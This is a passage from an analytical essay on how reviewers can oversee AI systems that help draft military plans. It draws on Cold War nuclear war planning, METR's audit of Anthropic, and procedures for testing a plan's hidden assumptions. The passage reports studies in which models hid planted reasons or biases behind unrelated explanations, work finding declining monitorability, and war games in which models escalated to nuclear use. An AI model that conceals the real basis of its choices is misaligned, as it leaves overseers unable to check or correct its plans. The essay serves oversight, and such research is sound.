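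Experience probably helped too. Miller worked on the problem for nearly a decade under three secretaries, while Kistiakowsky's briefings in Omaha had lasted three days. Kristensen points out that most administrations last only four years, a short time in the career of a nuclear planner. Still, Klinger made several of the main discoveries by asking why the planners did things they had long taken for granted. A team may need both someone who knows the history and a newcomer who will question established practices.

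The review began 14 months before Butler took over SAC, so it did not need a willing commander there to start. In 1990 SAC was still under General Chain and his rule of one weapon per target. But Butler had pushed for reform while on the Joint Staff, and his command of SAC probably made the results much easier to put into effect.

Because the team left policy alone, its findings were harder to reject. An officer who believed in the existing guidance could still agree that it did not require 17 weapons at Tiksi. But the team also had to accept goals such as near-certain destruction of the missile-defense site. In January 1992, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Cheney had again given the war plans to a very small group of Pentagon officials, though others in the Pentagon thought the questions had become too large for the department to settle alone.

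The planners also regained much of their influence once the discussion moved from individual targets to the size of the future force. SAC's 1991 Phoenix Study used the command's historical targeting data to develop rules of thumb, including 20 warheads for every eight aim points. Such rules can carry the excess in past plans into new ones. Kristensen found that the force that SAC's successor, Strategic Command, preferred in 1992 essentially became national policy. He noted that presidents could change how much damage they wanted, but the expertise to turn this into a number of weapons remained with the command.

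The end of the Cold War explains why the planners could remove the targets in Eastern Europe. It also helped the cuts last, because budgets and treaties were shrinking the arsenal and the planners had fewer spare weapons to find targets for. But it cannot explain Miller's first discoveries, which he made before it ended, and 17 weapons at Tiksi would have been just as excessive in 1985.

A later review under President Obama suggests how much politics mattered. Kaplan writes that the generals again agreed the country could do without about a third of its deployed strategic weapons, which would have lowered the limit from 1,550 to roughly 1,000. But they would not support the cut unless Russia made a similar one, and Obama did not order it. In 1991, Bush had invited the Soviet Union to match his reductions but made them without waiting for an answer.

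## Secure access to the AI systems that now help make plans

Frank Miller's team could show the excess in the SIOP once it had the target list, the weapons assigned to each target and the Blue Book. A team reviewing a plan that an AI system helped to write would need the equivalents: the inputs, such as intelligence reports and orders; the name and version of the AI model that produced the answer; and the prompts, which are the instructions that tell the model what to do. Software suppliers write some of the prompts, and users may never see those. The team would also want to see the alternatives that people rejected, and to run the system again with one thing changed.

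### What the military uses AI for

American military staffs use AI to rank targets, build war games and draft courses of action, the alternative plans a staff puts before its commander. Most of the public evidence about how well this works comes from the companies that sell the tools and the officials who buy them.

Thunderforge comes closest to the JSTPS's kind of work. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor. The project supplies the Pacific and European commands with AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement on a defense news site, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%".

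*Media Monitor* (2026), a short news item about the same company's booklet, makes the narrower claim that planning teams in an independent test finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as the control groups'. Mission analysis is one of seven steps in American joint planning. If it takes a quarter of the planning time and the other steps don't change, doing it in 36 percent less time shortens the whole process by only 9 percent. The item doesn't name the organization that ran the test or explain how it judged quality.

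Faster planning can make review worse. If agents cut the time per plan by 36 percent, a staff could write about 156 plans in the time it used to need for 100, and the same reviewers would have 36 percent less time for each. But the agents could help reviewers too. *Media Monitor* reports that they can build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that used to take specialists weeks. With such a tool, an overseer could have replayed the 1961 war game against ten different Soviet navies instead of only SAC's version.

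Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs find and rank targets. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved the system from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. Anthropic had wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and is now fighting the company in court.

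Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Those comments are evidence about preference and speed, but an officer can like a model's answers without knowing whether it ranked the targets well.

Press reports have also described the military using Claude, Anthropic's model, in the 2026 campaign in Iran. Without the system's logs, a reviewer can't separate the targets Claude suggested from those officers had already chosen, so it's unclear from the reports how much Claude influenced the attacks. The evidence for less dramatic uses is firmer. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes prototype apps, some of them AI bots, that experts built at Transportation Command during the war.

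Other tools are further from use. In October 2026, *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Harper, 2026) reported an agreement to develop an AI tool for joint campaigns at Special Operations Command. This shows only that somebody has agreed to build the tool. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) noted that early results elsewhere in the services have sometimes fallen short of the hype.

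### Who can see what

In 1960 nearly everything a reviewer needed was in one building in Omaha. With commercial AI, several organizations hold the pieces. The contracts are mostly not public, but the way companies build such software suggests roughly this division on a classified network:

| What a reviewer needs | Command using the tool | Software supplier | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Cleared staff only | Probably not |
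| How the company trained the model | No | No | Yes |
| Users' prompts | Yes | Cleared staff only | Probably not |
| The supplier's built-in prompts | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |
| Rejected alternatives | If the tool saves them | If the tool saves them | Probably not |
| Ability to rerun | While the same model is available | While the same model is available | Without the classified inputs |

Scale AI is the main supplier for Thunderforge. Palantir is the main supplier for Maven, where the models that replaced Claude include some from OpenAI and xAI. A reviewer at the command can read the inputs but can't find out how the model was trained to weigh them, while a reviewer at the AI company can study the training but can't read the inputs. Neither could do what Miller's team did unless somebody with authority over both the command and the company arranged it.

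The ability to rerun a plan may be the first kind of access that inspectors lose. An inspector might want to know why Maven ranked one site above another in the spring of 2026, when it still ran on Claude. By autumn the Pentagon was removing that model from its classified systems. The inspector could give the same inputs to a newer model, but a different answer might only reflect the change of model. The Pentagon should therefore require suppliers to preserve the model version used for any plan that a commander approves, along with its prompts and settings.

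Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, because that model might fall behind its rivals. Having several also makes it easy for a reviewer to get a second opinion, at least where the models don't share the same faults.

It can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to a document, or what it changed. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. A reviewer can assume that staff used AI on every paper from that office, but can't tell what it changed unless they kept their earlier drafts. Another official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, had no API, which would let other programs send questions to a model. Without an API, a reviewer who wants to test a hundred changes to an input has to type in each one by hand.

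### What the rules require

Congress made it policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further, with a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing such a decision as well as executing it. A war plan informs the decision, so the review's broader wording seems to cover a plan written by AI. However, a later administration can replace a posture review.

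Neither text specifies what the human has to know. SIOP-62 would have satisfied both, since people chose the targets, overruled the computer, approved the plan and would have launched every weapon. A reviewer can use these rules to insist that a person approve a plan, but not that the person understand it.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is more detailed. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that testing be realistic, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that ranks targets and leaves the attack to an officer probably falls outside that definition, even if the officer accepts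 nearly every suggestion. Anthropic's proposed contract terms on weapons had the same gap.

The US government also has some general duties to test AI. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for ethical AI call for auditable methods and data sources, and for testing throughout a system's life. A reviewer can cite these principles, but they don't give any particular reviewer a right to the records. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but exempts national security systems.

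The defense act for fiscal year 2026 comes closer by ordering the Pentagon to form a team to assess its AI models and to develop a common framework for doing so by June 2027. That deadline is too late for plans made in 2026. The assessments would also cover models rather than individual plans. A model can pass a general test and still produce a bad plan from poor intelligence or a badly worded prompt, so somebody would still have to examine the plan.

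### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the most thorough recent example of outside access, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It depended on the organization under review for its evidence, much as Kistiakowsky had in Omaha.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. That comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with nine for Kistiakowsky's party of three at the Omaha briefings. The METR team held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

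The material METR saw included training measurements, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented".

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

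Mowshowitz points out that someone with access only to public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to defend.

It also let METR compare two versions of the same document. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

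The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have assumed a larger gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had caught a simpler error in the previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence in any case, partly because the sample was small. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it agreed with the conclusion because there was better evidence elsewhere. Overseers should ask reviewers to judge both the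 conclusion and the argument for it, because a planner who gets the right answer from a bad argument may use the same argument next time, when the answer is wrong.

METR's access still had limits. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models, so it could reanalyze Anthropic's measurements but not repeat them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

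METR also disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. And METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

### What Anthropic held back, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the published assessment, and it described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

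METR was in a better position than GAO was in 1991, because METR had seen the evidence and could describe what kind was missing. But readers can't check METR's judgment, so they have to trust, for instance, its guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He granted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

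Anthropic's reason is a strong argument against publication. A rival that learned which research methods had worked could copy them, and faster progress everywhere could increase the risks METR was investigating. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

The same reason is much weaker against Byrne's committee, which doesn't build AI models. A leak is still possible, as it was with the Navy's civilians in 1961. But the committee could add only one reader by sending a technical adviser to Anthropic's office to read the report and say whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

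Anthropic's decision to drop the check on the division of computing power deserves more suspicion than the redactions. METR saw the redacted evidence and still published findings that Anthropic itself calls serious, but it could not report even a conclusion from the dropped check. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision. There may have been a good one, but a company might also drop a check because the answer would be embarrassing. An overseer should ask for a list of every check the planner refused or abandoned, along with the list of redactions.

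### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

More outside reviewers may soon have access to AI companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding.

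The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They could use that month to influence the standards, or they might have no agreed standards to audit against during that time.

Independence may be harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. An auditor who earns most of its income from one AI company would fail that test. The terms of the contract will matter more than the title of auditor, especially whether the auditor can publish a refusal and whether the company can dismiss it after a critical report.

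These audits would also miss much of what a reviewer of military plans needs. They cover model safety, including whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. A model could be perfectly safe in that respect and still recommend twice as many weapons as a task requires. Scale AI and Palantir, which supply the planning software, are not among the six companies.

Military users often have good reasons for secrecy, as Power did about bomber routes, but the Pentagon has acknowledged that its secrecy can also do harm. In October 2026 it announced a trial of AI for managing classified information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo in which the department blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" and called them a danger to its mission.

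The trial could release records that nobody had time to review. It could also mean that an AI system helps decide which records about AI-made plans a reviewer may read, so people outside the planning command should regularly check a sample of the records the system keeps secret.

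## Test an AI plan whose assumptions are not written down

Miller's team could look up the rules behind the SIOP in the Blue Book, but reviewers may find nothing like it even with full access to an AI planner. A language model learns from huge amounts of text, then from further training that rewards some answers over others. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of assumptions. If the model assigns too many trucks to a town, there may be no figure for expected truck losses that a critic can find and dispute.

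Part of an AI-made plan may still rest on written factors, because a model can call an ordinary program to calculate routes or losses. Reviewers can check that program much as they would have checked SAC's. It is harder to check what the model itself contributes, such as which options it considers, which risks it mentions and how much it treats as enough.

But reviewers can test an AI plan in ways that nobody could test a war plan in 1960. By the end of the Cold War the SIOP took 18 months to prepare, so no official could ask to see it again with one factor changed. An AI model can often redraft a plan in minutes. Reviewers can also ask it the same question fifty times in slightly different words, which the officers who prepared the SIOP would not have tolerated.

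### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

The obvious way to find an assumption is to ask the model why it chose the plan. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors combined. A logical chain of thought can fail this standard because its steps may have nothing to do with what produced the answer.

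Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models would disclose a planted reason for their answers. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein almost always appeared on the scientist list. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out, for either an outrageous reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). The expected names mostly disappeared from the lists. When they asked why, the models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a range of fields. Depending on the model, 1 to 18 percent of answers disclosed the outrageous reason and 14 to 71 percent disclosed the mild one.

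The researchers apparently asked this question even when the model had kept the expected name and there was nothing to disclose. That would make the rates too low for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept the name. It makes little difference for the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, which dropped the name at least 86 percent of the time and hardly ever gave the real reason.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a less artificial test than planting a thought. It added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that the user favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the 12 open models tested mentioned it in their written reasoning between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. A rougher count based on keywords found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Reviewers who see only the final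 answer may therefore miss an influence that is stated in the reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on who grades the cases. Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The reasoning text may also become less useful with time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

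There is also evidence in favor of asking. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's judgment on a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

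gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11 and 37 percent. If a predictor is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation, a gain of 30 percent means 30 percent fewer errors, which raises its accuracy to 86 percent. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore contained some information about how the models decided.

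But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose the first, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

About 7 percent of the explanations given by the best models in this study were highly misleading. If that rate held for a plan with 20 explained choices, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one explanation was highly misleading would be 77 percent. Nobody knows whether the rate holds for plans, which are much more complicated than a yes-or-no judgment about a patient. Reviewers should treat a stated reason as a starting point for their own checks.

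*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple follow-up test, which is to add one factor to the prompt and see whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor.

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | The explanation passes | The factor mattered and the model did not report it |
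| Decision stays the same | The factor may be decoration, or one the model weighed and found too small | The explanation passes |

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated a test of this kind and ran it on seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one case, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and an acceptable risk in another that was otherwise identical.

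Establishing that 3.7-point effect took 2,500 loan applications. An agency reviewing a single plan could find a large hidden assumption by rerunning the plan, but it could never detect an effect that small. To find small hidden assumptions, it would have to test the model on many similar cases before relying on it.

### What AI war games show about learned assumptions

Every briefing leaves gaps, and a model fills them with what it learned in training. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study published at King's College London in February, shows how much those gaps can matter. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

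On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which sounds like 95 percent of decisions. The games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had only a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 96 percent of games that long would include at least one. The study also found that both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of games.

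All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which the game's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. A model that played well would therefore have escalated. The briefings also described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and one briefing told the attacker that "this opportunity may not come again". No people played the game, so the models' rate can't be compared with a human one, and 21 games is a small sample.

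Payne answers the charge of priming by saying that the three models got the same state profiles and behaved very differently. This is a good answer for the differences between models, but it does not explain why nearly every game turned nuclear. The rules may have caused that.

Singer objects to the premise, arguing that political leaders would never hand a machine the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgment. He thinks AI is more likely to contribute to war through arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons. He is probably right about launch decisions, and Payne also says that nobody proposes to let language models make them. But General Power's staff had no authority to launch anything either. It shaped how a war would be fought by deciding which options the President could choose from, and an AI system that drafts options could do the same.

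In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. A reviewer who had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. Payne suspects that its restraint came from training that rewards answers people judge harmless, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

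In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 accurately described in its written assessments how its position was getting worse, but it held back anyway. Someone reading those assessments would not have known how it would behave.

In more than 300 turns, none of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even a minimal one. They may have learned in training that a leader who concedes always loses, or they may have understood correctly that concessions gained them nothing under these rules. A researcher could test this by changing the rules so that a small concession sometimes helps the side that makes it, then running the games again. If the models still never conceded, training would be the likelier explanation. In 1961 nobody could test how SAC's officers would have planned if they had been brought up differently, but a reviewer today can give the same briefing to several models,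 or several briefings to one model, and compare the results.

### A procedure for testing the plan

The following steps need no access to the inside of the model. They combine the tests above with methods from military and automated planning.

| Step | What the reviewers must decide | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the aim in writing | What result they need, by when, and how sure they must be | Officials adjust the aim after they see the plan |
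| 2. Have the model list its assumptions | Whether to ask in the same conversation or a new one | The list is long and sensible but omits the one that matters |
| 3. Have people list theirs | Whom to ask, including people outside the planning staff | They read the model's list first and merely comment on it |
| 4. Change one assumption at a time and rerun | How far to change it and how many times to run each version | They mistake random variation for an effect |
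| 5. Ask why this plan and not a named alternative | Which alternative to name | The model argues against the alternative without working it out |
| 6. Try cases with known answers | Which cases to use and what to hide from the model | The model learned the outcome in training |
| 7. Demand quantities the plan omits | Which quantities, for what area and period | The model gives a single total with no range |
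| 8. Record who accepted each remaining assumption | Who has authority over it | The record names a committee, and nobody in it remembers deciding |

Suppose a storm has cut off a town and a relief agency asks a model for a plan to feed it. The agency writes down its aim first: at least a 95 percent chance that food arrives within two days. The model proposes sending trucks by four routes. Each route has a 0.8 chance of being open, and one open route is enough. The plan therefore reports a 99.8 percent chance of success:

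1 − (1 − 0.8)^4 = 0.998

That calculation assumes that the routes close independently, the same assumption that caused trouble with missiles of a single type. Here the four roads all cross the same flood plain. If there is a 10 percent chance of a flood that closes all of them, the plan's chance of success falls below the agency's minimum:

0.9 × 0.998 = 0.899

This calculation assumes that 0.8 is the chance that a road is open when there is no flood. If the 0.8 already allowed for the flood, the answer would be 0.900, so the agency does not need to settle which meaning of 0.8 is correct.

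### List the assumptions twice

If the agency asks the model for its assumptions, it might get a list with the 0.8 for each road, the number of trucks, the fuel supply and the drivers' hours. A good model might also mention that it treated the roads as independent, but the agency shouldn't count on it. In this example, the most direct way to find the error is to ask a local road engineer who has not seen the model's list, because the engineer is quite likely to write down that all four roads flood together. An engineer who reads the list first may end up discussing whether 0.8 is too high.

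Listing assumptions is the basis of assumption-based planning, a method from RAND, Ellsberg's old employer. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. A newsletter article about the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. Such assumptions are also called load-bearing.

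Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* focuses on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could break them. For each one, planners choose signposts to warn them that it is failing, shaping actions to keep it from failing, and hedging actions to prepare in case it does. For the flood, the signpost could be the river level upstream. The agency could protect one road with sandbags as a shaping action and reserve a helicopter as a hedge.

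The result does not depend much on the 0.8. If every road had only a 0.6 chance of being open, the formula would still give 97.4 percent, well above the aim. An agency that spent an afternoon arguing about the condition of the roads would have been questioning the wrong assumption.

### Rerun the plan more than once

Changing the 0.8 and rerunning the plan would therefore have found nothing. The agency has to add the flood to the prompt, and it can do that only after somebody has thought of it. So people should make their own list before anyone changes the numbers.

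A single rerun can also mislead, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the model includes a helicopter in one run out of five, two runs of the same prompt will disagree about the helicopter 32 percent of the time. The agency could run each version of the prompt 20 times. A rise from four plans with helicopters to 14 would be hard to attribute to chance, but a rise from four to six would be weak evidence of a real difference.

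Reviewers can also ask the model what change would reverse its judgment. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models judge a text and then make the smallest edit that would reverse their judgment. The researchers fed the edited text back in to check whether the judgment reversed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. In 12 of 20 settings, the models did best when the researchers asked within the same conversation.

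When the researchers had the models first identify the reasons for their judgments, the edits looked more sensible to people but reversed the judgment less often. A reviewer who chose the method with the more convincing explanations would have chosen the less reliable one. The tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a film review was favorable, so the numbers may not carry over to plans, but the agency can easily use the same method. It can ask what new fact would make the model abandon the four roads, add that fact and see whether the model changes its plan.

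Several assumptions may also need to change together, as the missile example with four cautious estimates showed.

### Ask about a named alternative

"Why four roads, instead of three roads and a helicopter?" is harder to evade than "Why did you choose this plan?", which invites a general defense. Researchers in automated planning call the answer to such a specific question a contrastive explanation and the rejected option the foil. A good answer includes a properly worked-out foil and compares the two plans by the same measure.

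The model might reply that a helicopter is expensive and could add at most 0.2 percentage points, since the roads already give 99.8 percent. That is correct if the roads fail independently. The reply also gives the reviewers a second chance to notice the error, because it implies that all four roads will almost never close at once, which anyone who remembers the last flood can dispute.

Suppose the helicopter could carry enough food and would have a 0.7 chance of flying during a flood. With three roads and the helicopter, the chance of success is 0.963:

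0.9 × (1 − 0.2^3) + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.963

This meets the aim with one fewer road. Adding a fifth road across the flood plain instead would raise the original plan's figure only from 0.899 to 0.900.

Another method from automated planning, called model reconciliation, is based on the idea that people find a plan puzzling because their picture of the world differs from the planner's. The planner explains the plan by pointing out the differences that matter. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) tested the idea with students, who were given a map and a route and had a teammate whose map might show debris in different places. The first experiment examined whether people asked to justify a route would naturally do so by correcting the teammate's map. The second examined whether such explanations worked.

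The student explaining the route had the correct map, but an AI planner may not. In the relief example, the engineer's map shows the flood plain and the model's in effect does not, so the planner needs correcting. If everyone assumes that the planner explains things to the overseer and never the reverse, the engineer may end up apologizing for not knowing the procedures well enough, as Power thought Kistiakowsky should.

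*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, notes two further difficulties. The original method assumed that the person could reason as well as the planner, which an overseer of a more capable planner usually can't. Later versions explain the plan in a simplified form. Researchers have also shown that the same method can generate false explanations, made up of whatever would make the plan look right to the person. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on such methods, also covers cases where the planner is unsure what the person believes, or has to satisfy several people at once, as it would with a committee reviewing a war plan.

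These methods were designed for planners with an explicit model of the world, which a program can compare with someone else's. A language model doesn't have one, so reviewers have to infer its assumptions about the world from its answers.

People do not always ask for explanations when they can. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes an online study of 131 people who used a planning tool and could question it about its plans, with a bonus of up to £5 for a better plan. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to one explanation interface and 66 to another that used a language model. They kept only people who had finished the study and used the explanations at least once. That is reasonable for comparing two interfaces, but it leaves out overseers who approve a plan without asking anything, and they need the most help.

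### What a plan validator can check

A program called a plan validator can do some of the checking. It takes a formal description of the world, including the possible actions and the conditions each one requires, and goes through the plan one step at a time. It checks that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the plan ends with the goal met. For the relief plan, it could check that no truck has to be in two places at once, no load is too heavy and no driver works longer than the rules allow.

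This is well worth doing, because language models make such slips and a validator finds them quickly and reliably. But the validator checks the plan only against the description it is given. If that description contains four roads and no river, the relief plan passes. Someone still has to compare the description with the world, and people may be less inclined to do that once the validator has certified the plan.

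### Try a past flood and ask for the missing numbers

The agency could also test the model on a past case whose outcome the agency knows. It might give the model only what people knew the day before a flood, then check whether the resulting plan would have delivered any food. If the plan relies on the four roads and the flood closed them all, the agency will see the error. The test reveals this error only if the agency picks a flood, so it should include the worst cases on record as well as typical ones. The model may have learned the outcome in training, so the agency should also change the names and dates or use an unpublished case.

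The test case must resemble the place where the agency will use the plan. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that learned to recognize flooded buildings from pictures of Houston. Such a system may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper also cites research showing that few military models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. There are no past cases of nuclear war to test a whole plan on, but reviewers can still test parts of it, as the planners of 1960 could have tested their damage calculations on Nagasaki.

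Finally, the agency should ask for quantities the plan does not mention, as Ellsberg did when he asked the Joint Chiefs about deaths. The relief plan gives the chance that some food arrives, but not how much. Suppose each road can carry only 40 percent of what the town needs in two days. The town then needs three open roads, and the chance of that is 82 percent even without a flood. The plan assumed that one open road is enough, and asking for the tonnage would have exposed that assumption.

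### Record who accepted what remains

Some assumptions will remain unsettled after these checks. Nobody knows the exact chance of a flood next week, for example, but the agency can still work out how much it matters. The four-road plan meets the 95 percent aim if the chance of a flood is 4 percent and misses it at 5 percent, so the decision depends on whether someone is prepared to estimate the chance at 4 percent.

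Whoever accepts the estimate of flood risk should have the authority to order the helicopter instead. The record should include their name, the figure they accepted, their evidence and the river level at which they would change their mind. The model can estimate the risk, and a second model can criticize the estimate, but the town can't hold either model accountable if the trucks don't arrive.

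## Use AI critics on plans that people cannot check alone

The road engineer could find the flaw in the relief plan because the plan had only four roads. Miller's team spent well over a year reviewing the SIOP, and an AI planner could produce plans of that size much faster than any team could read them. Reviewers could have another AI system read the plan and report its faults, but they would have to decide which of the reported faults were real while knowing less than either system. Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight, and they use the term "judge" for the person or weaker model that has to make the decision.

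### One round of each method

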